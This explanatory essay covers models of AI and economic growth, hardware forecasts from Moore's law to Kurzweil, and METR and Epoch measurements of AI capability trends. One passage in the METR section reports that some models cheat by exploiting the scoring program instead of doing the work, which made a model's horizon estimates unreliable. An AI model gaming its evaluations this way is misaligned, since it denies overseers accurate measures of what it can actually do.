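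Leaving aside the years at school, the growth rate $g$ of the model's index of skill satisfies

$$g = a \times \text{average of } (1 - e^{-gs})$$

where the average is over working ages $s$. Zero growth always satisfies this equation. Positive growth is also possible if $a$ multiplied by the average working age is greater than 1.

The earlier working paper, *What Was the Industrial Revolution?* (Lucas, 2017), plots an example with a 45-year working life and $a$ equal to 0.08 or 0.02. If workers are spread evenly over those years, their average working age is 22.5. With $a = 0.08$, the product of $a$ and this average is 1.8, and the equation allows growth of about 4.6 percent a year. With $a = 0.02$, the product is 0.45, and skill stagnates. Shortening the working life to 20 years would also stop growth at the higher meeting rate, since the product would fall to 0.8.

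If skilled workers never died or retired, their average working age would rise without limit and growth would approach 8 percent a year, equal to the meeting rate. This is less than double the original rate, and growth still would not accelerate. AI systems that never lose their skills would have an advantage over people, but in this model that alone does not produce an intelligence explosion.

Copying could do much more, because it would spread skill much faster. But people in the model learn only from someone more skilled than they are, so identical copies of one AI system could not learn from one another. Lucas keeps this kind of learning from running out by assuming a distribution of skill with no upper limit. In a finite group with instant copying, everyone would reach the level of the best member and then stop improving until someone discovered something new. The result would be a level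 effect, though possibly a very large one.

Sandberg's point about copyable human capital is therefore strongest as an argument about the size of the workforce. Once developers had one AI system with an expert's skill, they could add experts as quickly as they could add computers, without repeating the training. As with Hanson's emulated workers, output could then grow explosively without any machine becoming more capable.

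Lucas thought that discoveries that immediately become common property, such as a new mathematical result, belong in the technology term $A$ rather than in human capital. An AI system's skill is similar because many users can benefit from it at once, though its owner can stop others from copying it. In this respect, copyable skill fits Kremer's theory of ideas better than Lucas's theory of individual learning.

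Kraikivski (2019), in *Seeding the Singularity for A.I*, cites Lucas's *Lectures on Economic Growth* once, in the opening sentence, as an example of economists using the term "rapid growth", but does not apply any of its models. The paper proposes an experiment to find out whether machine intelligence can grow on its own from roughly the level of bacteria. People would supply only the initial rules and computing resources, and algorithms would learn from data, acquire new skills and replicate themselves. Replication would preserve and spread what an algorithm had learned, much as in Sandberg's argument. Kraikivski reports no simulations, so the paper provides neither a growth rate nor evidence that Lucas's equations describe AI.

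### Catching up with the leader

Lucas (2000), in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, simulated how industrial growth might spread between countries. All of them begin poor and stagnant. In one country, the leader, income per person starts growing at 2 percent a year in 1800, and others follow at different times. Once a country starts growing, it grows at the leader's rate plus a bonus proportional to its percentage gap behind the leader, because it can copy existing technology. The bonus shrinks as the gap closes, so the country approaches the leader's income but never overtakes it.

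For example, suppose growth is $2\% + 2.5\% \times \ln(\text{leader's income}/\text{follower's income})$. Countries that start later then have further to catch up and initially grow faster:

| Starting year | Leader's income relative to follower's | Initial growth | Relative income after 50 years | Growth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 2.7 | 4.5% | 1.3 | 2.7% |
| 1900 | 7.4 | 7.0% | 1.8 | 3.4% |
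| 1950 | 20 | 9.5% | 2.4 | 4.1% |

Lucas used the model to forecast that income gaps between countries would narrow in the twenty-first century and that average growth would fall back towards the leader's rate. His 2004 essay similarly forecasts that growth in world production will fall from about 4 percent a year to about 3 percent, and that population growth will fall below 1 percent.

The record so far is mixed. Lucas and Sáenz report that the ratio of average income in the United States to that in Africa rose from 11 in 1950 to a peak of 16 in the 1990s, then fell back to about 11 by 2018. Late starters have generally doubled their incomes faster than early ones did. But Japan stopped catching up in the mid-1980s and has since fallen further behind the English-speaking countries, contrary to the simple model. World output grew 3.9 percent a year between 1950 and 2018, but slightly more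 slowly, at 3.6 percent, between 2000 and 2018. Population growth slowed by about as much, so growth per person barely changed.

The model offers another explanation for the long acceleration in world output. Suppose leaders and followers each produce half of it. If leaders grow at 2 percent while followers stagnate, the world grows at 1 percent. If followers then grow at 6 percent, world growth rises to 4 percent, and once they have caught up it falls back to 2 percent. The world economy accelerates for a time even though the leaders' growth rate never changes. Catch-up growth can't explain why the first country started growing, but it is a reason not to treat the acceleration of the past two centuries as evidence that growth at the frontier will keep speeding up.

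The same caution applies when one AI developer catches up with another. A follower can use published methods, hire experienced researchers or train its systems on the outputs of a better one. It may therefore improve much faster than the leader, then slow down once it catches up. Followers catching up could also make the average across all developers accelerate, so a forecast of the most advanced AI should use only the best systems available at each date.

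A more ambitious comparison treats humanity as the leader and AI as the late starter. Systems trained on human writing can absorb knowledge that took people centuries to produce, and on this view their progress should slow as they run out of human skill to copy. That could happen in fields where human examples are the main source of learning. But Lucas's follower slows because the model gives it no way to pass the leader, while machines can sometimes learn without copying anyone. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and became much better than the best human players. Games give quick and certain feedback, but in fields where testing an idea takes months of laboratory work, an AI system that had caught up with human experts might still have to wait for the same experiments.

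## Moore's law and forecasts from computing power

Computing is much easier to measure than Lucas's human capital, because a chip's transistor count, speed and price are all known. Since the 1970s, some forecasters have estimated how much computing a human brain does, extrapolated the fall in computer prices to find when that much computing would be affordable, and used that date as a guide to when machines might match people.

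### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, looked for the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component. Adding components to a simple chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but beyond some point too many chips come out defective and the cost per component rises. In 1965 the number with the lowest cost per component was about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He extrapolated from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

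The yearly doubling lasted the full decade. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then separated the growth since 1959 into three sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger, finer lines had raised density about 32 times, and cleverer circuit design accounted for the remaining factor of about 100:

$$20 \times 32 \times 100 = 64{,}000 \approx 2^{16}$$

Moore thought clever design could increase the number of components per chip by at most another factor of four, because the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980. His figures support this, since larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled that number every 1.7 years.

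People often quote a doubling time of 18 months, but Moore's 1975 paper gives two years. Over three decades, doubling every 18 months produces a millionfold increase, while doubling every two years produces only a 33,000-fold increase. Mollick (2006) finds it curious that a law with this history of revision came to be known as "the only stable ruler" for companies in a changing industry.

Doubling the number of components on a chip does not necessarily double its speed or the amount of computing it does per dollar. For decades the three measures rose together because, as transistors shrank, the power used by a given area of chip stayed about the same. Manufacturers could therefore add transistors and run them faster without overheating the chip. This regularity, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2004. Transistor counts kept rising, but clock speeds stalled, and chipmakers used the extra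 transistors to put several processors on one chip. Extra processors speed up a task only when programmers can divide it into parts that run at the same time.

### The cost of computing since 1850

Forecasts about machine intelligence depend mostly on computation per dollar. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, traced it from clerks with pencils to the personal computers of 2006. He measured computing speed relative to a person who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For later machines, he linked a series of tests, from addition times to programs that simulate physics or play chess. Over that period, the cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

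Almost all of the fall came after the Second World War. Mechanical calculators had improved slowly, and Nordhaus's best estimate for the break in the trend is 1944, two decades before Moore's article. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended this kind of measurement to 2022, using prices of individual processors instead of whole computers. The table converts both sets of growth rates into the time the cost of computing took to halve.

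| Period | Type of hardware | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.1 |
| 2005–2015 | Ordinary processors | 3.4 |
| 2015–2022 | Ordinary processors | 21 |
| 2006–2015 | Graphics processors | 2.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Graphics processors | 3.7 |

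The figure of 21 years is an average of four tests, and costs rose on one of them, which raised the average. On the two tests of how much work a processor completes in a given time, costs halved every six or seven years. Graphics processors matter more for AI because they do many calculations in parallel, as neural networks require, but their costs also fell more slowly after 2015.

The record therefore shows rapid but very uneven growth. A curve fitted in the late 1990s would have shown acceleration, because growth had been slow in the decade after 1975 and had since sped up to yearly doublings, while a curve fitted today would show a slowdown.

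Cheaper computing also didn't guarantee faster economic growth. Productivity growth weakened in many countries from the mid-2000s, while computing kept getting cheaper. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power is "in no way the binding constraint" on productivity, and that firms more often lack the skills and organisation to use it.

### Moravec's forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that it detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

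$$100 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 = 10^9$$

instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain, or 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, about one-thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is hardly an independent check, because nobody had measured that fraction.

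Supercomputers in 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the target of $10^{14}$ instructions per second. But Moravec argued that nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do, so the date that mattered was when that much computing power would cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

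The computers that ran individual AI programs had reached about 500 MIPS by 1998. If a cheap machine had that much power, it needed to improve by a factor of 200,000, which is 17.6 doublings:

| Doubling time | Date of crossing |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 |
| 18 months | 2024 |
| 24 months | 2033 |

Moravec's forecast was "before 2030", which left room for a slowdown. The method also tolerates large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If matching the brain took ten times as much computing power as estimated, computers would reach that level only 3.3 doublings later, a delay of three to seven years at these rates.

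In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he first estimated human equivalence at $10^{12}$ operations per second. His 1978 article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, suggested that human equivalence might come as early as the next decade. That would have required an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and nobody funded one. By the mid-1980s he had raised the estimate to $10^{13}$ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. The 1998 target required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but the date barely moved because newer data showed computing prices falling faster.

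### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec's price chart curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. Ray Kurzweil made this curve into a general law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that each stage of technology provides better tools for creating the next, and that success attracts more money. He counted integrated circuits as the fifth method of computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Among 49 machines, computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from then until 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

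*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the equations. Let $V$ be computing power per unit of cost and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and computers help to produce new knowledge:

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $dW/dt = c_1c_2W$, so knowledge grows exponentially. This is the case $r = 1$ of the general growth equation. Kurzweil then added the resources $N$ that people devote to computing, which also grow exponentially, $N = c_3e^{c_4t}$. Knowledge now grows according to

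$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1c_2c_3\,e^{c_4t}\,W$$

The growth rate itself rises exponentially, and if $W_0$ is the starting value, the solution is

$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left[\frac{c_1c_2c_3}{c_4}\left(e^{c_4t}-1\right)\right]$$

This is double-exponential growth, which never becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil preferred it to hyperbolic growth partly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. His "singularity" is therefore a period of extremely fast change, not a point at which growth becomes infinite. Moravec's own feedback equations appear in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999).

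The second layer of growth comes entirely from assuming that resources keep growing exponentially. The equations include no explanation for this resource growth, and they leave out any tendency for improvements to become harder.

For his forecasts, Kurzweil used a curve fitted to twentieth-century machines:

$$\log_{10} S = 6 \times 3.4^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} - 11$$

where $S$ is calculations per second for $1,000. The curve reaches $10^{16}$, his estimate for the human brain, in 2023. By 2049 it reaches $10^{26}$, which he equated with the brainpower of the entire human race.

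Kurzweil's claims about technology in general are harder to test than forecasts of calculations per dollar, whose errors can be measured, because nobody has a unit for technological progress. He held that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. That figure applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000 years.

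### How the forecasts turned out

Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, gives a rough test of both hardware forecasts. At full speed it does about $8 \times 10^{13}$ standard-precision calculations per second. Its price was a little less than $1,000 in 1998 dollars, so Moravec's target of $10^{14}$ calculations per second was nearly in reach seven years before his deadline. He was roughly right about the price of raw computation, although the comparison favors him because the card needs a computer around it and reaches full speed only on highly parallel work.

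By the same measure, Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was more than a hundred times too high. The card does several times more calculations at the low precision that neural networks can use, but even by that count the forecast was too high. His estimate of the brain's computing power was a hundred times Moravec's, and his curve required computing per dollar to double in less than a year by the 2020s, but costs fell more slowly after 2005.

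Kurzweil also expected that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that a new method would sustain the rate of improvement. Graphics processors did take over much of the work, as his theory suggests, but they improved more slowly than computers had in the 1990s. His best-known forecast, human-level machine intelligence by 2029, is still unresolved.

In 1999 Kurzweil also published many predictions about everyday technology. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 89 of 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct". Independent scores were lower. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, first checked ten randomly chosen predictions in *Assessing Kurzweil* and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then recruited volunteers, whose verdicts on the 2009 predictions were about evenly divided between right and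 wrong, a respectable result for ten-year forecasts. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half of the predictions for 2019 were rated strongly wrong.

Kurzweil's score differs from the volunteers' partly because of how the predictions are worded. A prediction that people will commonly use some device can be counted as true whether a few people use it or most do. The price of computing is a better test of his law, and it also shows that the forecasts become less accurate at longer range.

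### What hardware alone leaves out

Moravec's advisor, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that researchers lacked the theory. Moravec replied that between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but budgets shrank and individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Once the power available to these programs began doubling every year, programs that read text, recognised speech and drove cars on roads started to work.

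Later experience supports parts of both views. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Faster chips had made its basic method, which dated from the 1980s, practical, as Moravec would have expected. But the network also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which faster chips could not have provided. Today's language models depend on a network design from 2017 and on huge collections of text. The time horizons of AI systems have also doubled much faster than computing per dollar, so cheaper chips cannot fully explain their progress.

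A crossing date also depends on how much computing power it takes to match the brain, which nobody knows. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* uses $10^{16}$ calculations per second for a machine that does what each region of the brain does. To simulate the details of individual neurons, Kurzweil multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 1,000 calculations per signal, for a total of $10^{19}$. That is 100,000 times Moravec's estimate, a difference of 16.6 doublings. This difference delays the crossing by 17 years at one doubling a year and by about 61 years at the pace of graphics processors since 2015, so an error in the brain estimate shifts the date more when prices fall slowly.

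A computer could also match the brain's speed without matching what the brain has learned. Running at $10^{14}$ operations per second for 20 years, a computer would perform about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$, some 300 times as many, to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. Moravec partly anticipated this, as he expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside them, then copy the result. But his crossing date covers only the cost of running a machine.

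Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, treated hardware and software as separate questions and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. Separating them is better because a hardware trend can show when a certain amount of computing becomes affordable, but expecting the software to follow requires a further argument.

### What kept Moore's law going

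In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on chips were about 3 micrometres wide, engineers wrote many articles warning that chips were near their limits, citing problems with light, heat and stray impurities. Instead, progress sped up. Moravec explains that solutions had been waiting in laboratories for years, and that companies paid to develop them once the old methods neared their limits. The trend also became a target that firms tried to beat if they wanted to grow, and those that fell behind lost customers.

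This required a rapidly growing research effort. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They added up the research spending of chip companies and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. Research productivity is then

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of chip density}}{\text{effective researchers}}$$

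Density grew at a steady 35 percent or so a year, which doubles it every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Productivity therefore fell to one-eighteenth of its original level, or by

$$\frac{\ln 18}{43\text{ years}} \approx 6.7\% \text{ a year}$$

A research team in the early 1970s could thus contribute 18 times as much to each doubling as a team of the same size could in 2014. Over about 21 doublings, each took on average roughly 14 percent more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level while productivity fell this much, density would have been growing at about 2 percent a year by 2014.

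The smooth curve therefore depended on growing effort, which it does not show. This weakens the case for extending Moore's law just because it has lasted so long, since a forecaster also has to explain who will pay for the next 18-fold increase in effort. It also weakens Kurzweil's account, in which better tools should make each step easier, because the remaining problems became harder faster than the tools improved.

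### Time or cumulative production

Another explanation for falling costs is experience. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law, in general form, is

$$c = c_1x^{-b}$$

where $c$ is the cost of a unit, $x$ the number of units produced so far, $c_1$ the cost of the first one and $b$ the strength of learning. A 20 percent fall per doubling means that $b$ is about 0.32.

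Moore's law, stated as a trend in cost, makes cost depend on time rather than on total production. It is hard to distinguish from Wright's law when production grows exponentially, because if $x = e^{gt}$, then $c = c_1e^{-bgt}$, and cost falls at a constant rate over time. The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. With Wright's figure of a 20 percent fall in cost per doubling, costs fall 11 percent a year if total production doubles every two years, but 20 percent if it doubles every year. Under Wright's law, a boom in demand for AI chips should therefore make their cost fall faster, but it should make no difference under a pure time trend.

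Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared Moore's law with Wright's law in a 2013 study of 62 technologies, including chips, chemicals and energy equipment. They fitted each law to the early part of every record and used it to predict the rest. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, mainly because production had grown so regularly.

François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer used the Second World War as a sharper test, because governments then ordered weapons out of need and not because they had become cheap. In their 2022 paper, they attributed about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and about half to the passage of time. If the same holds for AI chips, heavy buying should speed up the fall in prices somewhat, but less than Wright's law alone would suggest. But weapons are very different products from chips, which depend much more on research.

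### Chips and spending in 2025 and 2026

Chipmakers are still shrinking transistors, but new generations of chips now bring smaller gains than they used to. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" generation in late 2025. The name no longer refers to the size of any part of the transistor. By TSMC's own figures, the new process fits about 15 percent more transistors into a given area than the version of its previous generation that entered production in 2023. Moore's two-year doubling would have meant a gain of about 100 percent.

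Manufacturers have made up some of the difference by joining pieces of silicon. Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022, the H100, has 80 billion transistors on a single piece. Its Rubin processor, announced for 2026, has 336 billion across two pieces. The number of transistors per product therefore doubled about every two years, as Moore expected, but the number per piece of silicon took nearly four years to double. Joining pieces gives buyers a more powerful product, but it doesn't by itself make each transistor cheaper.

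The computing used to train AI has grown far faster than either count. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. A related Epoch study found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Because the factors multiply, spending's share of the growth is

$$\frac{\ln 2.4}{\ln 4} \approx 63\% \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{\ln 2.4}{\ln 5} \approx 54\%$$

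Developers therefore got more than half of the growth by spending more on computing, including more chips and longer runs. The rest came from getting more calculations per dollar. Epoch estimated that the price-performance of AI chips improved by about 30 percent a year, which explains only part of this gain. Lower-precision arithmetic and better use of each chip probably explain much of the remainder, but developers can't keep halving the precision of their numbers.

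Kurzweil's second layer of growth, rising resources, has thus been the larger source of progress in AI training. But spending that grows 2.4-fold a year rises 80-fold in five years, turning a $100 million training run into an $8 billion one. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving by 30 percent a year, developers would need almost nine years to increase training compute tenfold, compared with about 20 months if compute grew fourfold a year.

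## Doubling times measured on AI systems

Training compute measures an input to AI systems, while METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure their capabilities. People soon compared the time horizon with Moore's law because both describe a fast-moving technology with one number that doubles at regular intervals. Both trends look like straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which makes them easy to extend.

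### How METR builds a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

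Skilled people then carried out most of the tasks, in more than 800 timed attempts. METR set the length of each task to the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the length.

Each AI system tried each task about eight times. METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures, in which the chance of success $p$ falls as the task gets longer:

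$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human, and $\beta$ controls how steeply the curve falls. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one-half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. For example, if $h$ is two hours and $\beta$ is 1, the system should succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the leading models' horizons, plotted against release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days.

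The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a system works on it, and AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and a system's chance of success varies from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

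### From 207 days to 89

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for models from 2019 onward, 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward. Later in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, the forecasting group AI Futures and the AI company Anthropic each put the doubling time at about four months, although the institute's figure was for the 80 percent horizon.

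The table projects each figure one year ahead. It starts from 12 hours, the horizon that METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4-fold | 41 hours |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 44 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 83 hours |
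| 4 months | 8-fold | 96 hours |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 206 hours |

The slowest of these trends reaches about a working week after a year, and the fastest reaches more than a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, which would end in January 2027 at 89 days per doubling and in spring 2028 at 207 days. Even the later date is more than a year earlier than Kwa and colleagues' central estimate of mid-2029, because recent models lie above their original trend line.

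The spread comes partly from the choice of starting year and partly from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. Since 2024, it was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones. The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models (by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4) and raised those for recent models (by 55 percent for GPT-5). METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

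The faster pace since 2023 has held up better than the 89-day figure. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, almost the same as the January estimate. METR published an uncertainty interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023, but none for the trend since 2024.

### Too few long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *How to game the METR plot* points out that there were also only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell. In January, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729.

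When a model succeeds on most of the tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the fitted curve. Until March 2026, METR's method included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Better performance on easy tasks can also lower the 50 percent horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR tried changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the curve could start higher and drop more steeply, so it crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

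A few tasks can change a horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve does. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that researchers' guesses are somewhat less accurate. The tasks listed as longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated. One attempt to correct for this lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but the real effect could be between zero and 60 percent.

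Errors like these affect the doubling time less than they affect any single horizon. If every horizon were twice too high, correcting them would lower the trend line without changing its slope. An error that affects only the long tasks is more serious, because recent models are the ones that succeed on them. Suppose horizons seem to double eight times in two years, or once every 91 days. If the last horizon is twice too high, they really doubled only seven times, or once every 104 days. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) credits Tom Cunningham with pointing out that errors in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

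Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Models can also sometimes cheat, getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. In June, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. That range covers 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it does not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model released in September.

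### Reliability and other kinds of work

Many uses require a success rate above 50 percent. In the 2025 paper, 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, but they doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, so 80 percent horizons reached a given length about 16 months after 50 percent horizons did. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80 percent horizon was only about an hour, although the failures on easy tasks exaggerate the gap.

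METR can't measure 99 percent horizons. Doing so would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with mistakes in fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. This matters for forecasts about jobs, because an employer may not want to hand over a task that an AI system gets wrong one time in five, especially if the errors are hard to spot.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Models also succeeded less often on messier software tasks, with unclear goals or scarce resources, but they improved on these about as quickly as on tidy ones.

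The doubling time can depend on the test conditions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Much of the faster growth in METR's series therefore probably comes from models making better use of written reasoning and tools. But this test is also running out of difficult questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of 37 benchmarks, which made the fitted curve less suitable.

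### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks and does not use the time humans take to complete tasks. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI system is, so researchers can compare systems that took different tests and add harder tests when the old ones become too easy.

On this index, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose at a rate of about 16 points a year. The index therefore shows one speed-up, in 2024, followed by steady growth.

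Steady gains on the index are compatible with horizons that double every few months, because the two scales work differently. In Epoch's model, a system's chance of success depends on the difference between its capability and the difficulty of the test. METR's curve has the same form, but with the *logarithm* of the horizon in place of capability. Adding a fixed number of points to the index is therefore like multiplying the horizon by a fixed factor.

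A rough conversion shows how well they agree. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by 24.2 points, while METR's January estimates rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or 5.9 doublings. That is about 4.1 points per doubling, so

$$\frac{15 \text{ points a year}}{4.1 \text{ points per doubling}} \approx 3.7 \text{ doublings a year}$$

or one doubling every 100 days. METR's older estimates for the same two models, 5.4 and 138 minutes, give one every 126 days. Both results fall between METR's own figures of 89 and 131 days. The conversion depends on a single pair of models, so it can't show which doubling time is right, but it gives no sign that the two measures disagree about the pace since 2024. They would disagree if one had kept rising steadily while the other slowed or sped up. For 2026, only the index is usable, and it shows neither change.

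### When the scale determines the shape

Ord argues that this problem affects any attempt to say whether AI progress is accelerating. In chess, for example, a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. If chess programs gain the same number of points each year, their progress is linear in rating but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and nobody has shown that either scale is the natural one.

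Switching to a scale with an upper limit can remove a finite-time singularity, but taking logarithms can't, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Ord compares a time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs before something goes wrong. As failures become rarer, this time grows without limit, while reliability only approaches 100 percent.

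Suppose a system makes mistakes at a constant rate and one mistake ruins a task. If its 50 percent horizon doubles from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent. Progress that is exponential in the horizon therefore slows down when measured by the success rate.

If the rate of mistakes falls each year by a quarter of its original value, a horizon that starts at 1 hour grows to 1.33, 2 and then 4 hours, and becomes infinite in the fourth year. The curve is a hyperbola with a singularity, but the system has only stopped making mistakes on this kind of task. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a coordinate singularity, meaning that it disappears when the same facts are put on another scale.

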